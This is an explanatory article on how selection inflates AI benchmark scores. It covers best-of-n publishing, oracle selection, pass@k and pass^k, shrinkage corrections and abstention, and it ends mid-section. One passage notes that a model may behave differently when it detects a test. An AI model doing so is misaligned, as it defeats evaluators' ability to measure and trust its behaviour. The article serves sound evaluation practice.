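# When the evaluated system influences which of its outputs get evaluated

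## What gets chosen, who chooses it, and what the score should mean

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, grades its outputs and reports a score. Readers usually treat a score of 60% as a forecast that the system will solve about 60% of similar tasks in the future. That forecast is reasonable if the evaluator decided in advance which outputs to grade, but much weaker if the system or the company that built it helped decide. Developers try several versions of a model and publish the score of one. Agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to work through long tasks, make several attempts and submit the one they rate highest. This can happen without anyone lying, but the meaning of the score then depends on how the graded outputs were chosen.

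Suppose a company gives the same 100-task test to ten identical copies of a system, each of which solves any given task with probability one half. Their scores will vary by luck, so one might get 44 and another 53. On average, the best of the ten will get about 58. If the company publishes only that score, a buyer will expect a system that solves 58% of tasks but receive one that solves 50%. The test was fair and the grading was correct, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from choosing which score to publish.

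In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times, unchanged, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from open-source projects. One configuration, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9%, with single runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who published only the best run would report a score 2.5 points above the average without changing the system. Across twelve configurations, the gap between the worst and best runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

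### Terms

An attempt is one run of a system on one task, whether or not anyone reports it. The toy example has 1,000 attempts. A candidate is any output, run or model version that someone could have put forward for evaluation. The example has ten. In practice, many candidates are checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The selector is whatever picks among candidates: a person, a rule, a scoring model or the agent itself.

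Readers can rarely find out the denominator, the total number of attempts or candidates from which the reported ones came. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has a column for the number of runs, but the column counts runs submitted to the leaderboard. A team that ran its agent nine times and submitted two of those runs would be listed with two.

The target quantity is the number that a score should estimate, such as the success rate of a single attempt. Selection bias is the average gap between a score and its target quantity that arises because someone chose the score after seeing it. For the top scorer, this gap is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely. Each candidate $j$ has a true level $\tau_j$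 and an unbiased score $\hat{\tau}_j$. The difference $\hat{\tau}_j - \tau_j$ averages zero for a candidate named in advance, but more than zero for whichever candidate scores highest when several are close.

### Where the evaluated side gets to choose

There are at least seven points at which the choice can enter.

- The model version. The developer chooses, often from a long row of checkpoints. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit", with different models standing in for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts. Developers have also tried out unreleased versions privately on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.
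- The tasks. A developer that reports its own score decides this too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.
- The number of attempts. Usually the developer sets it, though an agent may start over on its own initiative. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% when any of five attempts could count.
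- When to stop. Here the system increasingly decides. In the benchmark that Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, built from 26 long engineering tasks, 91% of trials ended with the agent's own final submission. A developer can make the same choice from outside, by repeating a test until a good score turns up.
- Which runs to exclude. The developer decides, or whoever processes the logs. A refused or garbled answer can count as a failure, drop out of the data or trigger a retry. Cole and colleagues close this off with a rule: an invalid submission is the agent's failure and gets the lowest score.
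- Which output to submit. In agent benchmarks this is commonly the system's choice. An agent building a machine-learning model may produce many versions in a day and put forward the one that did best on its own validation data.
- Which result to publish. This is nearly always up to the developer. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes two models whose best runs both scored 0.80, although one of them could not reach that level reliably. A table of best runs would make them look equal.

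Some of these choices are harmless. Epoch AI states on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its evaluations use 484 tasks, the ones it has validated on its infrastructure. Dropping a task is a problem if the reason has to do with how the model performed on it, as when a task is dropped because the model failed it. A broken test environment can be a neutral reason. If the number of missing tasks is known, a reader can at least calculate the range in which the full score must fall. A system that solves 70% of 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full 500, depending on the other 23. This calculation is impossible for an unknown number of discarded model versions.

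Small choices also combine to produce many versions of the same experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 variants of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and a few other settings. A published paper would typically report one variant and leave no record of the rest. As Vaccaro grants, behavioural experiments allow more freedom than a benchmark with fixed tasks and a fixed metric, so this range does not show how much benchmark scores would vary. But a developer who publishes one model's score can likewise leave the other models unmentioned.

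*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by model providers as frequent, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that labs report only flattering benchmarks or tune their models for the ones they report. It compared estimates of model capability from nine benchmarks on which a leading lab had publicly reported a score at least once with estimates from ten on which none had. Either practice should make the labs' models look stronger on the nine. The null result is a fair reason not to assume that every developer's figure is inflated. However, a comparison of nineteen benchmarks could miss a modest effect, and an industry-wide average can't show whether any particular score is inflated.

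### Choosing within the system and choosing after scoring

An evaluator should not forbid a system from picking the best of several outputs, even if this inflates scores, because many products pick among their own outputs in normal use.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a coding system that generates ten candidate edits for each software issue, each paired with a test that the model wrote itself. The system runs the tests and keeps the three edits that pass the most of them, and then a dedicated selection stage picks one. The selector receives the issue description, the relevant files and the candidates, but not the benchmark's hidden tests. The system would handle a customer's real bug in the same way, so the score of the final edit is a fair score of the system. The maintainers of SWE-bench take this view, and call systems that make several attempts and review them "totally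 valid solutions".

In OWE-Bench, every model ran each task eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a mean score of 54.6%, which rises to 68.3% if only the best-graded run on each task is counted. A user cannot get the higher score this way, because a real job has no hidden grade to use in choosing a run. Cole and colleagues report both numbers and correctly present the higher one as what repeated attempts can reach.

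*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) calls the two practices self-selection and oracle selection. Under self-selection, the system picks its final result without seeing the hidden test score. In the paper's experiments, the submission that counts is the one with the best validation score reported by the agent. Oracle selection uses the hidden test score to pick the result, so it gives an upper bound rather than a fair score. Only self-selection would work on a task whose answer nobody knows yet, which is a quick way to tell the two apart.

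Prompt tuning is a less clear case. A developer tries fifty prompts on a benchmark, keeps the one that scores highest and ships it with the product. The prompt is part of the system, but the developer chose it using the same scores that will appear in the report. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions. The retrospective question is which prompt happened to score best on these items. The operational question is what average score to expect on new tasks if the developer ran the same tuning procedure again, with the same budget, and used whatever prompt came out of it. A buyer normally cares about the operational question, but the winning score answers the retrospective one. So the tuned prompt may stay in the system, but the developer should not report its winning score as the result. The developer needs to measure the chosen prompt again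 on data that played no part in choosing it.

Even a selector with no access to the answers can spoil a comparison, depending on what the comparison is meant to show. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two language models that score 62 and 58. If both ran inside the same harness (the software that feeds a model its prompts, tools and memory), the gap supports a claim about the models under that setup. But if each ran inside its own optimized agent, with its own retries and selector, the gap is between two complete systems, and the higher-scoring system may well contain the weaker model. SWE-bench supports the first kind of comparison with a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, on which every model runs in the same minimal agent loop.

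### Problems that resemble selection

Like selection, training on test data, or contamination, produces scores that fall on new tasks, but it does so because the model has seen the test items and may be reciting from memory. Xu and colleagues point out that selection bias persists even on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise. Developers who have never seen a test question can still inflate their score by entering twenty versions and publishing only the best. Knowing how many versions were tested helps to tell the two problems apart. A lone candidate, fixed in advance, has no selection bias, so if its score drops on new tasks of equal difficulty, contamination becomes a likelier explanation.

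A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. This changes the outputs themselves, whereas selection changes only which outputs reach the evaluator. Grading a random sample of outputs corrects for selection, but a model that behaves well throughout the test will still pass.

Measurement noise is the easiest to confuse with selection, because selection exploits it. Noise alone lowers a score as often as it raises it. It is also hard to eliminate. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, and the scores of their Qwen3-32B configuration still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. Error bars account for noise much better than for selection, since the usual formula assumes that someone chose the candidate beforehand.

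### Questions to ask before reading the number

Published reports seldom settle these matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. On average the outside parties' entries filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result. The developers' entries filled in 0.0%. An evaluator will therefore have to ask:

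1. What should the score estimate: a single attempt by the model, or the complete product with its retries and its selector? Without an answer to this, the other answers are hard to use.
2. How many candidates were there, counting model versions, prompts and full runs, and how many of them did anyone score? The number submitted is not enough.
3. Who or what picked the reported one, and what information did the selector have at that moment? Any access to the evaluation's own scores makes the result a chosen maximum.
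4. When did the developer fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping? The best evidence is a preregistration, a dated public statement of what the developer will run, count and report, made before the results exist.
5. What happened to attempts that crashed, timed out, produced a refusal or cheated? They may sit in the score as failures, or they may have vanished from it.
6. Which other results exist for the same system, on this benchmark or a similar one, that the developer has not published?
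7. Has anyone measured the chosen candidate again on fresh data? If so, that second score is the one to read first.

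## How far choosing the best result raises a score

An evaluator who knows how noisy each score is and how many candidates there were can calculate how much the best score overstates the winner's quality. The calculation is simplest if all the candidates are equally good, because then the winner's lead is pure luck. Real candidates usually face the same tasks and differ in quality, and both reduce the overstatement.

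### Equally good candidates

Suppose that $n$ candidates all have the same true level $\tau$. Candidate $j$ scores $\tau + sZ_j$, where $s$ is the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in one score) and $Z_j$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score goes to whichever candidate drew the highest $Z$. On average it exceeds the truth by

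$$s\,e_n, \qquad e_n = E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)].$$

To find $e_n$, start with the chance that a single draw falls below some value $x$, written $\Phi(x)$. The chance that all $n$ independent draws fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging $x$ over that density gives

$$e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

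where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the general version, which covers the second-highest draw, the third and so on. For two candidates the integral works out at $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. For more, a computer can evaluate it numerically.

| Candidates $n$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_n$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

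The first few candidates account for most of the increase in the score. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than one more.

On a pass/fail benchmark with $N$ tasks and true success rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 500 tasks and a true rate of 70%, that is about 2.05 percentage points. The best score among ten equally good candidates exceeds the true rate by about $1.54 \times 2.05 = 3.2$ points on average, so a developer would publish 73.2% on average for a system that solves 70%. The same formula gives the eight-point gap in the earlier toy example, where the standard error was 5 points.

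The ten Qwen3-32B runs by Bjarnason and colleagues offer a rough check of the formula. It predicts that the best run will score 2.9 points above the average, and the actual gap was 2.5. One set of ten runs can't prove much, but there is good reason to expect a smaller gap than the formula predicts, because all ten runs used the same 500 tasks.

### Candidates that face the same tasks

If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, every candidate's score goes up. This shared luck doesn't help any one of them to win, so it adds nothing to the winner's curse. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. Each error then splits into a shared part and a private part:

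$$s\left(\sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_j\right).$$

Here $F$ is the same draw for everyone and $\varepsilon_j$ belongs to candidate $j$ alone. Choosing the top score means choosing the highest $\varepsilon_j$, while $F$ averages out to zero. The inflation becomes

$$s\sqrt{1-r}\;e_n.$$

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to calculate the averages of ranked values at any common correlation from the averages at zero correlation. With $r = 0.75$, the multiplier is one half, so the 3.2 points in the example fall to 1.6.

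Disagreements can be easier to think about than correlations. If two candidates each have a 70% success rate and $r = 0.75$, one passes and the other fails on about 10.5% of tasks. The quantity $s\sqrt{1-r}$ equals the standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. An evaluator who has the task-by-task results can calculate that standard error directly, without estimating $r$.

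Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined twelve families of sibling models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71, which would leave a little over half of the inflation in place. In families they trained themselves, ordinary fine-tuning produced siblings with median correlations between 0.42 and 0.58. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the models so little that the median was 0.81.

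An evaluator can easily measure the wrong correlation. One of Yang and Chen's families consisted of five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen2.5 model, scored by averaging their results on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. Pooled over all the questions, the correlation was 0.90, mostly because MMLU supplies most of them. But the average gives both benchmarks equal weight, so GSM8K, which is smaller and noisier, contributed 91% of the chance error in the score. The correlation between the scores themselves was only 0.46. An evaluator who used 0.90 would multiply by 0.32 instead of 0.73 and so underestimate the inflation by more than half.

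The correlation also depends on what counts as a random draw. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than single questions, as the random units, the correlation in the same family rose to 0.92. This increase doesn't mean that choosing the best result raises the score less, because shared noise raises $s$ along with $r$ and leaves the product $s\sqrt{1-r}$ unchanged. For the leaderboard's top claim, the same switch raised the correlation between the two rival models from 0.57 to 0.76, but the gap between them barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.53 standard errors. The values of $s$ and $r$ should therefore always come from the same sampling assumption.

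An average correlation can also mislead, because a family with many near-copies and one odd member has a high average even though the odd member gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score. Yang and Chen therefore use the lowest correlation in the family. They apply it to 27 variants, the number of Llama 4 versions Meta tested before one release. Depending on the correlation, the best of the 27 has to clear the same significance threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent tries.

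### Candidates that really differ

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) studied the same effect in business decisions, where a manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value is disappointed on average. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors, as in the table above. It shrinks when the options differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If the three true values lie one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard errors and to 0.07 at three, where the manager picks the right option 98% of the time.

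Xu and colleagues give an example with two models and a benchmark of 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates are 50% and 60%, the winner's score exceeds its true rate by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. When the true rates are 50% and 50.5%, the average excess is about 1.25 points, almost the same as if the rates were equal, and the worse model wins 43% of the time.

The near-tie also shows that a winning score can be too high relative to either the winner's own true rate or the better model's. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the winning score averaged 51.51%, which was 1.23 points above the winner's average true rate of 50.28% and 1.01 points above the better model's 50.5%. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) prove in *Valuing Winners* that the difference between these two gaps, here 0.22 points, always equals the regret, which is the performance lost by sometimes picking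 the wrong candidate. A buyer who wants to know how the chosen model will perform needs the first gap, which matches selection bias as defined earlier.

Nobody knows the true gaps between real candidates, so it helps to describe them with a distribution. Suppose the candidates' true levels scatter around an average $m$ with standard deviation $t$, following a bell curve, and each score adds independent noise with standard error $s$. The scores then scatter with standard deviation $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, and the best of $n$ lands above $m$ by an average of

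$$e_n\sqrt{t^2+s^2}.$$

Some of this lead is real, because better candidates tend to score higher. To find out how much, consider all candidates that get a particular score $y$. Their average true level lies part of the way from $m$ to $y$, and the fraction is the covariance of true level and score divided by the variance of the score:

$$b = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

The same fraction holds for the winner. If $m$, $t$ and $s$ are known, then hearing that the other candidates scored lower adds nothing to what the winner's own score already tells us about it. The winner's expected lead therefore splits in two:

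$$\underbrace{e_n\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{e_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{illusory}}.$$

On a leaderboard that rates models in points, with $t = s = 10$ and twenty candidates, the best score will be about $1.87 \times 14.1 = 26$ points above the average candidate's. A company that tests twenty variants and releases the top one therefore releases a model that is about 13 points better than its average variant, and luck adds about another 13 points to the model's score. The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena is about how much of such a gain is real and how much is luck.

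Testing more variants increases the real gain and the gain from luck by the same factor, so a high $n$ by itself can't show that a winner's lead is mostly luck. The share due to luck depends on the spread of true quality compared with the noise. The following table shows this for ten candidates on the 500-task benchmark, with $s = 2.05$ points.

| True spread $t$ (points) | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Illusory part |
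|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

A developer choosing among ten nearly identical checkpoints is close to the top row. A developer choosing among ten very different designs may be close to the bottom row, where the winner leads by more but its score overstates its true performance less. If the candidates share tasks, the noise in these formulas should include only the part that candidates don't have in common, $s\sqrt{1-r}$.

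### Shrinking the winner's score

The fraction $b$ leads directly to a corrected score. Instead of reporting $y$, report

$$\hat{\tau} = m + b\,(y - m).$$

This is called a shrinkage estimate because it pulls the score back towards the average. The noisier the score, the more of its lead over the average the estimate removes, from almost none for a precise score to almost all for a very noisy one.

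Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 500 tasks. The scores average 68% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best is 73%. If the noise is independent, its standard error is about 2.1 points, so it accounts for about 4.4 of the scores' variance of 9. The remaining 4.6 or so reflects true differences between versions. That makes $b$, the true share of the variance, about 0.52, and the corrected score about 70.6%. An outsider who sees only the 73% can't make this correction, because the average $m$ and the spread of true differences $t$ depend on the other versions' scores, which only the developer has.

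If every candidate has the same standard error, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. Berman and colleagues likewise find that taking the top scorer works well for choosing, even if its score is a flawed forecast. The ranking can change if some candidates were tested on more tasks than others. For example, one version might score 73% on 100 tasks and another 72% on 2,000. With $m = 68$ and $t = 2$, the first shrinks to 68.8% and the second to 71.2%, so the second is the better choice.

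Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of remedy, combining each estimate with prior expectations before acting on it. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularized the idea, objected that the right prior is often far from obvious. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when someone has selected the result. They add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

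Xu and colleagues show that shrinking scores towards a poorly chosen prior can remove little of the error. In their simulation, modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the leader's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Using one prior fitted to all 173 systems still left an error of 1.10 points, probably because a public leaderboard includes many old and weak systems. These make $t$ look large, so $b$ comes out close to 1 and the correction is small, even though the few systems competing for first place are nearly tied. A resampling method did much better in the same simulation. When a developer picks the best of its own versions, $m$ and $t$ should describe the versions it chose from, not the whole field.

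### Scores with heavy tails

The results above assume bell curves. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. The effect of heavy tails depends on whether they occur in the noise or in the true quality.

If the noise has heavy tails, the inflation is larger and keeps growing as candidates are added. For example, if the errors follow an exponential distribution, shifted to average zero, with the same standard error as before, the best of ten overstates by 1.93 standard errors instead of 1.54, and the best of a hundred by 4.19 instead of 2.51. A success rate over hundreds of separate tasks is fairly safe from this because the average of many bounded results has a distribution close to a bell curve. The danger is greater with very few tasks, with groups of tasks that fail together, or with a metric such as speed-up or profit, where one extreme result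 can dominate the average. Yang and Chen's guarantees don't cover these cases.

If true quality has heavy tails, an extreme score deserves more trust. Perhaps most variants of a model are nearly the same, but once in a while one is a real breakthrough. A formula known as Tweedie's handles this, provided that the noise itself is still normal:

$$E[\tau \mid y] = y + s^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y).$$

Here $f$ is the density of observed scores across candidates. Its slope is negative above the peak, so the formula lowers high scores. If $f$ is bell-shaped, this gives exactly the shrinkage estimate above. If $f$ has a heavy upper tail, it falls more gently, and the formula lowers outstanding scores less. However, estimating the slope of $f$ far out in the tail requires many candidates, and a developer with ten versions has almost no data there.

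### Candidates built from earlier scores

So far the list of candidates has been fixed before anyone looked at a score. But developers and agents often test a prompt, keep the changes that seemed to help, and build the next prompt on them. When they do, the number of tests badly understates the amount of selection.

A developer has twenty possible edits to a prompt, none of which makes any real difference on new tasks. On the benchmark's particular tasks, each edit randomly raises or lowers the score, typically by about 1 point. The developer tries the edits one at a time and keeps those that raise the score. About half are kept, so each edit tried adds 0.4 points on average. If the effects add up, the final prompt scores 8 points higher on the benchmark but is no better on new tasks. Picking the best of twenty separate prompts with the same noise would gain only 1.9 points. Testing the edits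 one at a time gains more because it in effect picks the best of all $2^{20}$ combinations of edits, more than a million, with about twenty tests.

Using new test data in every round would keep the final score unbiased, but the sum of the gains reported in each round would still be too high. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for better prompts, reports a chained gain of 29.4% over successive rounds and calls it optimistically biased. Each round promoted a winner whose measured gain was partly luck, and chaining the rounds compounded the luck. The paper's appendix corrects for this by shrinking each promoted gain toward the average. Because the noise was larger than the spread of the true gains, each gain moved more than halfway to the average.

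Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, accepted every update to conventional prediction models that raised the validation score, then checked the updates on data set aside from the start. Depending on the collection of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates brought no improvement on the set-aside data. Among gains of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points. These are not language models, and the study counts a tie as a failure, which makes the smallest gains look somewhat worse. Still, the pattern fits what shrinkage predicts. Small gains are also easy to accept without much thought, and a long series of them can slowly make a system worse.

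$e_n$ has no simple replacement here because the candidates depend on the noise in earlier scores. Yang and Chen's guarantee excludes candidates built from benchmark feedback. Zhang and colleagues instead target the operational quantity described earlier. Their method starts only after the search has ended, when it freezes a shortlist and scores it on tasks the search never used.

### Longer tests

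The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks. Among equally good candidates, the inflation of the leader's score falls at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues give a planning table for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the leader's expected inflation below 1 point would take about 630 tasks, below half a point about 2,500, and below a tenth of a point about 63,000.

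These figures matter because new records are often small. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the inflation that Xu and colleagues estimate for the current leaders. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the first-place score is inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest estimate is for a test with 50 tasks and the smallest is for one with 988.

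A longer test helps more if the candidates really differ. With ten candidates and a true spread of 2 points, moving from 500 tasks to 2,000 cuts the illusory part of the winner's lead from 2.3 points to about 0.7. The real share of the lead rises from about half to about four fifths, because the longer test distinguishes the candidates better.

Extra candidates offset some of this benefit, but slowly. A developer who goes from ten equally good candidates to a thousand needs a test about 4.4 times as long to keep the inflation the same. This holds only if the developer fixed the candidates in advance. In the example with twenty edits, the inflation grows in proportion to the number of edits, so doubling them would require four times as many tasks to keep the inflation the same.

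## Counting repeated attempts at the same task

Selection can also happen within a single task. If a system makes five attempts at every task, an evaluator can count a task as solved when an attempt chosen in advance succeeds, when at least one of the five does, or only when all five do. Each rule suits some purpose, but they can give very different scores for the same attempts.

Take a task that a system solves on 70% of its attempts, and suppose that the attempts are independent.

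| Measure | The task counts as solved if | Score with five attempts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate | one attempt, named in advance, succeeds | 70% | How often does the system work if I run it once? |
| pass@k | any of $k$ attempts succeeds | 99.8% | How often does it find a solution, if I can recognize one? |
| pass^k | all $k$ attempts succeed | 16.8% | How often does it work every time? |
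| Majority vote | the most common answer is right | 83.7% (with two possible answers) | How often is its usual answer right? |
| Best of n | the attempt that a selector picks succeeds | 16.8% to 99.8% | How well do the system and its selector work together? |

Best-of-n scores can range widely because they depend on the selector. A perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct, so its score equals pass@k. The worst possible selector fails unless every attempt is correct, so its score equals pass^k. Picking at random gives the single-attempt success rate.

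### Estimating pass@k

Measuring pass@5 by making only five attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeds gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generated 200 samples for each programming problem and calculated pass@k for $k$ up to 100 from the same data.

Suppose a system makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain only failures. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore

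$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 3 of 10 attempts are correct and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts, and 21 of those picks contain only failures. The estimate is $1 - 21/252 = 0.917$.

This estimate is unbiased. If the system's true success rate on the task is $p$, any given set of $k$ independent attempts contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. The formula averages over all sets of $k$ attempts, so its expected value is exactly $1-(1-p)^k$, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also shows.

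Putting the observed rate of 3/10 straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so an unlucky set of attempts lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky set raises it. If the true rate is 30%, the true pass@5 is 0.832, but the estimate averages only 0.760 over many sets of ten attempts. The unbiased formula gives more than 0.832 when three attempts succeed, 0.778 when two do and 0.5 when one does, and it averages 0.832 over many sets.

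The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes.

An evaluator has to calculate both measures for each task before averaging them. A system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on every measure. A system that solves each task half the time also has a single-attempt rate of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

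*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that both formulas also assume independent attempts under a fixed setup. If the first attempt leaves a half-finished refund in a database, the second is an attempt at a different task.

### How far the scores diverge

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with the database reset before each attempt. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 89.4% on at least one of 20, and 10.9% on all 20, so it solved 78.5% of tasks only some of the time. Claude Opus 5 led Qwen by 15 percentage points on single attempts and by 37 on tasks solved all 20 times.

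The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one setting of Bank-World, with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once and a Claude Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini solved none that consistently. Chance could easily explain the two-task difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the six-task difference.

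Some papers treat pass@k as a measure of a model's capability. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to indicate capability and pass^3 to indicate reliability, and reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. One argument for this reading is that developers can train a model to produce its occasional successes more often. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after further training.

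A high $k$ also rewards guessing. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Grading errors add up in the same way. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred wrong programs will pass.

### Picking one answer from many

Chen and colleagues' results also show how much the score depends on the information the selector has. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem. It solved 44.5% when it generated 100 samples per problem and the selector picked the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems, which is the score under oracle selection. The simple selector therefore achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement.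 Selecting by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of their average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

Better selectors can gain much more. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), the Stanford coding system described earlier, tests its own candidate edits. It resolved 57.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and had generated a correct edit for 69.8%.

Majority voting needs no scoring model, but it only helps if the right answer is the system's most common one. With two possible answers and five votes, a success rate of 70% rises to 84%, while a rate of 40% falls to 32%. Voting is harder for programs than for numbers or letters, because two correct programs may look nothing alike. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, handled this by running its programs on generated inputs and grouping the programs that behaved the same way. Correct programs tend to behave alike, while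 wrong ones fail in many different ways, so the largest groups were more likely to contain correct programs.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) also introduced its own measure, n@k, the percentage of problems a system solves with $n$ submissions chosen from $k$ samples. The limit on submissions imitates competitions, which penalize wrong entries. The system could choose its submissions using only information available to a human competitor, such as the example tests in the problem statement. Filtering with those tests eliminated more than 99% of the samples. With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it drew a thousand samples and 34.2% when it drew a million. A success rate "within ten submissions" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples they were chosen from.

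Research benchmarks sometimes report the result of oracle selection as an agent's performance. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight machine-learning research problems and three rounds of up to 100 steps on each. It defined performance as the best score from any step on the held-out test set, then kept the best of the three rounds by the same test metric. The published figure could be the highest of up to 300 test scores.

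This rule also favours agents that complete more steps. The AI Scientist completed all of its steps, while Claude Code stopped after 7% of them on average. Excluding steps that crashed, The AI Scientist had roughly 240 scores per problem and Claude Code had 17. Zou and colleagues attribute The AI Scientist's better results to its broader exploration. Some of its leads look too large to be luck, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of broader exploration from that of having far more scores to choose from.

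### Declining to answer

A system also affects its score when it declines to answer. Evaluators describe this with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. (Some authors, including Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), use "coverage" for something else, namely the share of problems that at least one sample solves.)

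Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (coverage) | 50 | 95 |
| Right | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90% | 74% |
| Right answers out of all 100 | 45% | 70% |

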